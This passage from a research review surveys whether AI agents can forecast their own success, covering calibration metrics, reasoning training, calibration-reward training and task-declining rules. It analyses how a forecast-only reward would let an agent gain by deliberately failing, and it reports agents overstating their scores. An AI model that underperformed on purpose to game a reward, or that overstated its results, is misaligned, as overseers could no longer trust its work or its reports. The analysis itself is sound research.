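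Ordinary models also gained when the researchers showed them three examples of this slow, self-questioning style. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA.

| Base model | Ordinary model | Ordinary model shown slow thinking | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The Qwen row uses R1-Distill as its reasoning model. The prompted models did at least as well as the trained ones, which suggests that most of the gain comes from reasoning itself and that reasoning training mainly makes models reason without being prompted. The comparison is rough because the ordinary models had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77 under the main experiment's prompt.

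### Different kinds of training and different kinds of question

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models trained in two ways. Distillation teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, while reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. The paper tested the models on mathematics, science, logic and factual questions. The table shows some results for models with 32 billion parameters. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA is the set of hard factual questions mentioned earlier.

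| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 10% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen (distilled) | 66% | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| AIME | Skywork (reinforcement) | 51% | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5 | 39% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 63% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Skywork | 64% | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen2.5 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
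| SimpleQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 7% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleQA | Skywork | 7% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

ECE fell partly because the success rate rose. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it is close to that sum when the model is overconfident at nearly every confidence level. On GPQA the sum is 81% for the ordinary model and 84% for the distilled one, so average confidence probably changed little, and ECE halved because accuracy rose by 23 points. But AUROC also rose by 0.20, so the distilled model got better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

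The results for Skywork on AIME are harder to explain away. Its developers built it by further training the distilled model. It had a lower ECE than that model and a higher AUROC, at 0.93, even though its accuracy was 14 points lower, which should have made its overconfidence worse.

Results from DeepSeek's much larger models show that ECE can be misleading on its own. On SuperGPQA, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3. R1's accuracy was 21 points higher, but its AUROC was only 0.01 higher.

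Zeng and colleagues also report that distillation often lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. The success rate distorts this measure too, because a forecaster guessing at random scores the share of answers that are wrong. On AIME that share fell from 90% to 34%, so the lower scores may be weak evidence that the model had become worse at spotting its errors.

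Reasoning training did little to help models predict their success on factual recall. The AUROC on SimpleQA stayed within about 0.02 of the ordinary model's at every size, and the distilled models' ECE was worse. The small reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual set, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, the distilled one 76 and Skywork 63. When Skywork answered questions that the ordinary model had declined, it was right 3% of the time, with an ECE of 0.65. DeepSeek-R1, which also rarely declined, was right on 11% of such questions. Reasoning models don't always have these problems. In earlier tests, OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and declined more often.

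One model used in both studies, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains on TriviaQA. Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time. But it is right only 7% of the time on SimpleQA, and a model with that accuracy that never stated a confidence below 55% would have an ECE of at least 0.48.

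LifeEval, the test about ages at death, controls for the success rate better than any of these comparisons, because the five reasoning models scored 54.2% and the six others 52.8%. The reasoning models were still better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Michael and colleagues also found that the average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models gave finer estimates too, stating a multiple of 5% in 61% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. However, the two groups differed in more than reasoning. The second included older and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, and some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables.

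More reasoning does not reliably improve calibration, however. When Yoon and colleagues extended the reasoning by appending the word "Wait", calibration did not consistently improve. In *System1-Arena* (2026), letting four open models reason for up to 2,048 tokens sometimes raised their accuracy but worsened their Brier scores, because they became more confident in their remaining wrong answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a factual question on which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began unsure, invented supporting details as it reasoned, and ended up confident in a wrong answer. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), cites work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment less accurate, and distillation into smaller models weakened self-assessment further.

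Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning on verifiable answers damages calibration, leaving models far too confident when they are wrong. They attribute this to a conflict between the changes that raise accuracy and those that reduce calibration error. Their result is compatible with the gains above, because a model can become more confident in its remaining errors while its overall ECE falls, as happened with the trained search agent described earlier. They propose training confidence separately, which belongs with the methods for training forecasts directly.

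### Doubt in the written reasoning

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "I'm not sure", which look like signs of self-knowledge. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether such phrases go with right or wrong answers. They collected 15,282 pieces of written reasoning from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Eight of the models worked with text alone and seven also took images. GPT-4o read each piece and marked which of nine behaviors it contained. For each behavior, the researchers then calculated its lift:

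lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their answers, depending on the question set, while ordinary models did so in 4% to 28%. Among the text models, answers containing doubt were right less often, with an accuracy lift of −14 points. GPT-4o labelled answers as showing calibrated confidence when the certainty they expressed matched the strength of their reasoning, and this trait had a lift of +80 points. But reasoning models showed it no more often than ordinary ones, with rates of 66% and 68% respectively on the MATH-500 mathematics problems.

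A negative lift would be useful for forecasting, because doubt that appears mainly in wrong answers is a warning sign. But the doubt might show only that the problem is hard, without helping to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. To test this, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. With reasoning, attempts that contained doubt succeeded as often as those that did not. In the ordinary version, attempts that contained doubt were 9 percentage points less likely to succeed. The reasoning version expressed doubt more often, but its doubt was less informative about whether an attempt would succeed.

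The result for calibrated confidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before marking the attempts. It could easily judge a confident wrong answer overconfident and a confident right answer well founded. The outcome alone did not determine the mark, since GPT-4o marked only 3% of the text models' lucky guesses (right answers with flawed reasoning) as calibrated. But a model with good self-knowledge should also be calibrated when it fails, by stating low confidence, and GPT-4o marked under 2% of the wrong attempts in the Qwen3-4B data as calibrated. The label seems to measure sound and confident reasoning more than agreement between probabilities and outcomes.

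Expressions of doubt may also be partly a matter of style. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had been trained on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. The version trained on reasoning examples already expressed doubt in 33% of its answers, compared with 1% for the other. Similarly, when Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model became more overconfident on TriviaQA (ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.11), but its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.84).

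### Forecasts while the work is still to come

The coding experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, in which agents forecast their own success after every tool call, included four models with reasoning turned on: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Barkan and colleagues expected these models to forecast better because they thought reasoning training encourages calibrated confidence and changes of course. The four models did about as well as the others or worse, both in overconfidence and in AUROC. The lack of any advantage is more telling because any gain in success rate from reasoning should have reduced overconfidence automatically.

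GPT-5.1 was the only OpenAI model that ran both with and without reasoning, so it gives the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its AUROC rose significantly by the end only when it ran without reasoning. With reasoning, it was the only OpenAI model whose AUROC did not improve as it worked. This is one pair of runs, though, and a significant result in only one of them does not show that the two differ. The comparison is also more about using reasoning than about reasoning training, because GPT-5.1 had the same training in both runs.

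The gains on questions may not carry over to agents because a model can often check an answer to a question by thinking, such as by redoing a calculation or trying each multiple-choice option. After one tool call on a software problem, an agent may not have opened the file that contains the bug, and it can't work out what is there by thinking alone. The 4,096-token limit may also have been too low for reasoning to help.

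Results from question answering support the idea that the information a model has matters. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), nine models stated their confidence on 100 questions before and after reasoning. Accuracy generally rose with confidence at both points, but the relationship was usually cleaner after reasoning. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the stages in between by showing Qwen2.5-7B increasingly long portions of its own solution to a mathematics problem and asking each time whether it could solve the problem. The model's answers moved steadily towards a firm yes or no. This shows growing certainty, but the test's AUROC measured how well early answers predicted the model's own final verdict, not whether its solutions were right.

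A model that could accurately forecast its success before starting could also choose how much reasoning a task needs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four sets of tasks and found that they cannot yet make this choice from the task description. The choice is hard because models often had a higher overall success rate at higher effort but failed some tasks that they solved at lower effort.

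### Reasoning agents from 2026

Nearly all of the strongest agents of 2026 use reasoning, so it is hard to find a comparable model without it. But reasoning does not guarantee good forecasts. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested in early 2026 are all reasoning models, and their forecasts were poor at every stage, as described earlier.

*AgentTime* (2026) tested newer agents on ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks with hidden tests. After finishing the work, the agents estimated their own scores without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to how well they had done on each task. Both often predicted scores near 80%, even on tasks where they had done much worse.

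Two later models, asked to estimate their scores in a separate turn after the work, erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, and for several runs it estimated scores in the mid-90s when the true scores were below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

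Agents in this research rarely underrate their work, but one that does is not necessarily better at judging itself than one that overrates its work. An agent that gave every run about an 85% chance of success would overrate itself on hard tasks and underrate itself on these two, much like the agent that always forecast 95%.

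## Can agents be trained to predict their own success?

Reasoning training rewards a model only for right answers, so any improvement in its forecasts is a side effect. Researchers can also reward the forecasts directly by comparing each one with what happened. Training might improve both calibration and discrimination, while recalibration can fix only calibration.

Models trained to predict whether they will answer questions correctly become much better calibrated and lose little or no accuracy. The most detailed test on agents used small models in text games. Their calibration improved greatly, mostly because they learned how rarely they succeed. They also learned to recognize earlier which tasks they would fail, but there is little sign that they learned to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

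### A reward for accurate forecasts

Suppose an agent states the forecast c, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common choice of reward is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

which is the Brier score turned around so that higher is better. As shown earlier, if the agent's true chance of success is p, the squared error averages (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The average reward is therefore 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it disappears when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by forecasting 30% and 0.43 by forecasting 90%. Nobody has to know p, because the outcomes of many attempts push the forecast towards it.

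Used alone, this reward can encourage an agent to fail on purpose. An agent that accurately forecasts its chance of success, p, loses p(1 − p) on average, but it can avoid that loss by deliberately failing and forecasting 0%. Adding one point for each success removes this incentive, because an accurate forecaster's average reward becomes 1 + p², which rises with p.

| True chance of success | Average reward, forecast only | Average reward, forecast plus one point for success |
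|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate failure) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 |

The reward for success has to be large enough. If it were only half a point, an agent with less than a 50% chance of success would still do better by failing on purpose. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result for proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score doesn't meet the paper's condition because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With one point for success and a logarithmic penalty, an agent does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. A larger reward lowers that threshold, but not to zero.

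### Training on single answers

Damani and colleagues applied the combined reward to question answering, in a method they named RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the remaining text often didn't contain enough information to be sure of the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and then the probability that the answer was correct.

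For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward only for right answers, and trained a second 7B model as a classifier to judge that model's answers. The table also shows averages over six question sets that none of the models had trained on.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
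| The same, judged by a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first row is consistent with a model that states 100% for nearly every answer, because its ECE equals its error rate and its forecasts don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. RLCR largely fixed both problems but lowered accuracy by about one point. Its advantage over the classifier is clearer on unfamiliar questions, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large. On mathematics problems, the classifier separated right from wrong answers better than plain RLCR (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67).

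Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to write the same analysis of its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09, still far lower than the ordinary model's.

### One forecast before reasoning and one after

In RLCR, the model gives a forecast only after it has answered. In CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, it also gives one before it starts to reason. CALIBER trains the early forecast to match the success rate of a group of responses to the same question, and the late forecast to match the outcome of the single response. If two of eight responses are right, the target for all eight early forecasts is 25%, while the target for the late forecasts is 100% for the two right answers and 0% for the other six.

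The late forecast needs its own target because a model given the same target for right and wrong answers to a question would not learn to tell them apart. The argument for training the early forecast on the group's success rate is a little weaker. A Brier reward on single outcomes has the same best forecast, because those outcomes average out to the success rate, so using the group's rate mainly makes the signal less noisy.

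When Finlay and colleagues trained both forecasts at once, the early forecasts collapsed to a handful of values. The training algorithm compares each response's total reward with the average for its group, and the reward for the early forecast hardly differs within a group, so differences in the other rewards outweighed it. The researchers therefore trained the early forecast alone for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7B model and the first 100 of 500 with a 30B model.

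They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods on mathematics problems. The rows below differ in when the model gives its forecast and in the target used.

| Forecast and target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for forecasts | 0.211 | 0.50 | 0.162 | 0.53 |
| After the answer, single outcome (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.75 | 0.029 | 0.81 |
| After the answer, group success rate | 0.079 | 0.79 | 0.039 | 0.79 |
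| Before reasoning, group success rate | 0.070 | 0.68 | 0.023 | 0.51 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.80 |

CALIBER was less accurate than the model trained without a reward for forecasts, by 0.9 points at 7B and 1.6 points at 30B. Finlay and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the same test problems they report results on, so all the figures are probably slightly better than they would be on new problems.

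The CALIBER row gives scores for forecasts made after the answer. The row above it gives the only scores for forecasts made before reasoning, and they are discouraging. The 30B model had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51, so it had probably learned to state its average success rate for almost every problem. Its AUROC on factual questions from TriviaQA was 0.50. The 7B model did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.68 on the mathematics problems and between 0.55 and 0.61 on three other sets.

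To test whether the choice of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. On new kinds of questions, the swapped version had a higher ECE than CALIBER in all six comparisons. The 30B model's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.26 with the targets swapped and 0.11 with CALIBER. On the mathematics problems, the swap worsened the 30B model's calibration but left the 7B model's about the same.

The effect on discrimination is less clear. A model trained to forecast only after answering, with the group's success rate as its target, ranked answers about as well as CALIBER did, and slightly better on TriviaQA. A model can't learn from that target to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, so much of the ranking on these sets probably reflects how hard each question is. CALIBER's model did use its answers to some extent. On the new question sets, the 7B model raised its forecast by 5 points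 on average when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Ma and colleagues propose a target halfway between the two, and apply the reward for the forecast only to the text that states the forecast. Finlay and colleagues tested only the halfway target. Its results were close to CALIBER's, with an ECE of 0.059 at 7B and 0.027 at 30B.

### Scoring every step of an agent's attempt

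An agent's actions are harder to score one by one than answers are. Several different actions may all be reasonable at the same point, and a reasonable action can still lead to a failed attempt. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, avoids judging single actions and scores the forecast at every step against the final outcome of the attempt. (Xuan and colleagues' reward for tool-using agents, mentioned earlier, scores confidence in the answer.)

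Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the agent chose one action from a list and stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the attempt would eventually succeed. Training then repeated the following cycle 120 times:

1. The agent made six attempts at each of four tasks, with up to 30 steps per attempt.
2. Each attempt received a label of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and every step in it received the same label.
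3. Each step earned the Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)², for its forecast, plus a small reward for stating the forecast in the right format.
4. The training algorithm made the agent's text at a step more likely if this total was positive, and less likely if it was negative:

(Y − average Y for the task's six attempts) + (step's reward − average reward for the task)

The first bracket favors actions from successful attempts, and the second favors accurate forecasts. If the agent forecasts an 80% chance of success at a step of a failed attempt, the Brier reward is 0.36, whereas a 20% forecast would have earned 0.96. The two brackets have equal weight, as the argument about deliberate failure requires.

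Before training on live attempts, Hathidara ran a version that needed less compute, using recorded attempts with one recording per game. It covered ALFWorld (the household simulation), TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows how well the forecasts at all steps separated successful attempts from failed ones.

| Environment | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC, step number and text length only |
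|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The gains are large, but the last column shows that a predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's text matched or beat the trained forecasts except on WebShop, where the test included only 18 to 23 successful steps. The same effect let a step counter beat agents' forecasts in the work of Lin and colleagues. The trained forecasts did contain information beyond step number and text length. After Hathidara removed the part that those two factors could explain, the trained forecasts had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments, while the untrained forecasts fell to about 0.5. On ALFWorld, though, the randomness in the untrained model's choice of words predicted success better than the trained forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.74.

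The exact formula for the reward made little difference. On WebShop, six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training on the task and format alone gave 0.56.

### Learning the base rate

Hathidara trained four variants of the agent for the live version on ALFWorld. The variants differed in how they weighted successes and in an extra term that kept forecasts from bunching at 0% or 100%. On 128 new tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agents succeeded in 19% to 20% of attempts, about the same as the 20% before training.

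Most of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, although a fifth of its attempts succeeded. The average forecast was 48% before training and between 8% and 16% afterwards. An agent that always forecast the share of its steps that belong to successful attempts would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were in the same range, so over whole attempts they did no better on this measure than a constant forecast.

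The forecasts in the first three steps were more informative. A constant forecast for those steps would score about 0.16, while the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157 and the untrained agent scored 0.229.

The extra term probably explains why some forecasts remained too high. In the simplest variant, the reward at each step included 0.4 × c(1 − c), which is largest at a forecast of 50%. Adding this to the Brier reward moves the best forecast from p to

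(p + 0.2) / 1.4

With a success rate of about 5% per step, the best average forecast under this reward is about 18%. The agent's forecasts averaged 16%. Two variants used a different extra term that rewarded forecasts for differing from the group's average, and their forecasts averaged about 8%.

### Separating hard tasks from bad attempts

A forecast can rank an agent's steps correctly for three reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the step's position may predict the outcome, since long attempts usually fail. Hathidara separated these reasons by changing which forecasts the AUROC compares.

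The pooled AUROC compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one, so task difficulty, step number and foresight about the particular attempt can all raise it. For the between-task AUROC, Hathidara replaced each forecast with the average forecast for its task, which leaves only task difficulty. The within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty. The strictest measure also compares forecasts only at the same step number, which leaves only foresight about the particular attempt.

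| Measure on ALFWorld | Steps | Untrained | Four trained variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | first only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Pooled | first three | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks | first three | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Within task | first three | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Within task, same step number | all | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

Only the pooled scores improved clearly in all four variants. Hathidara had chosen the within-task score for the first three steps as the main test in advance, and no variant passed it. On the same tasks, within-task scores fell slightly after training, but the changes were too uncertain to interpret because only 7 to 13 tasks had at least one success and one failure both before and after training.

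The gain therefore came from recognizing tasks that the agent would fail, mainly by recognizing them sooner. With its randomness turned off, the untrained agent forecast 50% at the first step of every task in a 64-task check. After a few results from the game, it already ranked tasks quite well. The quarter of tasks with its highest average forecasts over the first three steps had a success rate of 56%, against 20% overall. After training, the agent could do some of this ranking at the first step, when it had read the task and chosen an action but hadn't seen the result. Training didn't help a user who waits three steps and then keeps the more promising half of the tasks. Those tasks succeeded 36% of the time before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

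The training signal helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, lower forecasts get more reward at every step, including the first, so the agent learns to give low forecasts for that kind of task. Only tasks with both successes and failures provide information about what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

The results on TextWorld were more hopeful. On tasks where the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, both statistically significant gains. The gain disappeared by the fifth step. All attempts at a task start from the same description, so an improvement at the first step has to come from the action the agent has just chosen. The agent may have learned to notice when it had made a poor first move.

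This evidence is fragile, however. The overall within-task score for the first three steps was 0.48 before training and 0.51 after, both close to chance. An agent trained only to state its forecasts in the right format scored 0.52. Hathidara could not determine how much of the early gain came from rewarding accurate forecasts and how much from the agent stating a forecast more consistently.

These results come from small models in simple worlds, with one training run per variant. On ALFWorld, a 14B model's pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be chance, and too few tasks had mixed outcomes for a useful within-task test. Hathidara learned little from live training on WebShop because the agent succeeded in under 2% of attempts. The results don't show whether a much stronger coding agent, which can run tests on its own work, would learn more about its attempts.

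### Estimators outside the agent

A separate model can predict an agent's success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the probability of success from a finished trajectory. The model uses 48 features, which describe how the agent's token probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, their values in the first and last steps, and the number and length of the steps. A variant keeps only the most useful features.

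The table compares that variant with the agents' stated forecasts on three question sets. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, estimator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Unlike the agents, the estimator learned from known outcomes, which gives it an advantage in the ECE comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all of the improvement is in calibration, and recalibrating the agents' stated forecasts might have achieved the same. The AUROC gains on the other two sets are more impressive.

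How well the estimator works also depends on the kind of question it was fitted on. Zhang and colleagues fitted one on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was as good as that of an estimator fitted there directly, but its ECE was 0.50 because its probabilities reflected the very different success rate on MMLU-Pro. Fitting one estimator on seven sets at once worked better. On GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools, its ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for an estimator fitted on GAIA itself, although its AUROC was lower (0.65 against 0.69).

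Other estimators predict the outcome while the agent is still working. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces a coding agent's trajectory to a sequence of moves between 25 types of activity. For SWE-agent, a popular coding agent, its estimator had an AUROC of 0.66 after a tenth of the trajectory, 0.73 after half and 0.77 at the end. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe of Qwen-2.5-7B's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round of a text-based crafting game. Both estimators did far better than most agents' own mid-task forecasts.

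These scores are pooled, though, so task difficulty may account for much of them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs behind a typical pooled AUROC compare two attempts at the same task by the same model. They fitted their own predictors to the early turns of coding agents' attempts. For three Llama models in SWE-agent, the pooled AUROC after five turns was 0.69 and the within-task AUROC was 0.54. The within-task AUROC rose to 0.65 after 20 turns, among the attempts that lasted that long. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, with 67,074 trajectories, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. Estimators outside the agent therefore have the same difficulty as Hathidara's trained agents.

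A forecaster that only wants to know how hard a task is doesn't need to watch the agent. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrow a method from the design of school examinations. They give each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and calculate

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

One method estimates the difficulty of tasks from published results, then trains a model to predict the difficulty of a new task from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and the reference solution. On its scale, an agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher succeeds 73% of the time.

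The predictors' AUROC on new tasks was 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.76 to 0.79 on three harder sets, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. These scores are much higher than those of agents' advance forecasts, but they pool many agents, so a baseline that ignored the task and stated each agent's average success rate already scored 0.66 to 0.73 by ranking strong agents above weak ones. The predictors also read the tests and the solution, which an agent doesn't have when it starts. With only the problem description, the AUROC on SWE-bench Pro was 0.72, against a baseline of 0.66. When the predictor had seen no examples from the task set being tested, performance fell further, to 0.67 to 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro.

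A fairer comparison uses a single agent and only information available before the work starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted Qwen3-Coder-480B's success from the issue text and the project name, with an AUROC of 0.62. The three agents that Kaddour and colleagues asked to predict their success in advance had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. The tasks differed, but agents' advance forecasts may be about as good as those of a simple text classifier.

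When a record of earlier attempts at the same task exists, it predicts success much better than the trajectory does. In a test with 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the outcome of each attempt from the same model's other attempts at the task and got an AUROC of 0.89. Reading the whole trajectory without that record gave 0.73. Using both gave 0.92, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103, so adding the trajectory improved the ranking slightly and the probabilities hardly at all.

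## Do agents decline, stop or ask for help when success is unlikely?

A success forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. An agent could use its own forecast to decide whether to decline a task, stop partway or ask the user a question, though the right choice also depends on the stakes. In one experiment, models accepted or declined paid work largely in line with their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so the models took on work they could not do. In other tests, models responded poorly to changes in cost, and agents using tools often carried on after encountering a clear reason to stop.

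### The break-even rule

Suppose a success is worth G, a failure costs L, and declining the task neither earns nor costs anything. An agent with a probability p of succeeding gains an average of

pG − (1 − p)L

by trying. This is above zero only if

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, and it depends only on the stakes.

| Gain from success | Loss from failure | Attempt the task if the chance of success is above |
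|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | 0% |
| $3 | $1 | 25% |
| $1 | $1 | 50% |
| $1 | $3 | 75% |
| $1 | $19 | 95% |

The scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues discuss are special cases, with a threshold of 0% on SWE-bench and 75% when a wrong answer loses three points. If an attempt uses resources worth k whether or not it succeeds, such as computing time, the break-even probability rises to (L + k) / (G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. Here k includes only resources not yet spent, so money already spent on a half-finished attempt is no reason to continue.

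The average gain from an attempt also equals (G + L) times the gap between p and the break-even probability, so a wrong decision loses little when p is close to break-even. A forecast that is too high does harm only when it is above break-even and p is below. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42% of the TBLite terminal tasks, but its average forecast was 80%. If each success earned one dollar and each failure lost one, attempting every task would lose an average of 16 cents per task, while the average forecast implied a profit of 60 cents.

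In the earlier example of ten tasks, where each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, agent A attempts everything and loses $2, and agent B declines everything and earns nothing. Agent C forecasts 60% even for the tasks it fails, so it also attempts everything and loses $2. After recalibration, C attempts only the four tasks it can complete and earns $4. Recalibrating A avoids the $2 loss but earns nothing. If each failure cost $2, the break-even probability would be 67%, and C would earn $4 without recalibration.

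### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gave models this kind of choice. The prompt described the model as a software contractor whose goal was to maximize profit. It then offered nine contracts, one at a time, each for one of the short Python exercises described earlier. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in the conversation, along with the running profit, so the model could learn from its record.

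Barkan and colleagues arranged the contracts so that each model could complete half of them overall. They used only exercises that every model had solved or every model had failed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced any exercise that no longer met this condition. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can be arranged in 2⁹ (512) ways. The researchers made one sequence for each arrangement, filling the places with random exercises of the right kind. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would break even on average. A model that predicted its results perfectly would accept half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

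The table compares two of the models over the nine contracts.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts accepted | almost no change | fell to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| Average forecast | almost no change, far above 50% | fell somewhat, still far above 50% |
| AUROC of the forecasts | rose slightly | did not improve |
| Profit per contract | stayed near zero | rose |

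Declining more contracts does not by itself earn a profit. If a model accepts a share h of the contracts it can complete and a share f of those it cannot, its average profit per contract is (h − f) / 2. A model that accepts half of the contracts at random makes nothing on average, while one that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others also accepts half but makes 20 cents per contract. Sonnet 3.5's forecasts must therefore have contained some information about which contracts it could complete, but at first it accepted too many of both kinds to profit from that information. It resembled agent C, except that it corrected its choices much more than its forecasts.

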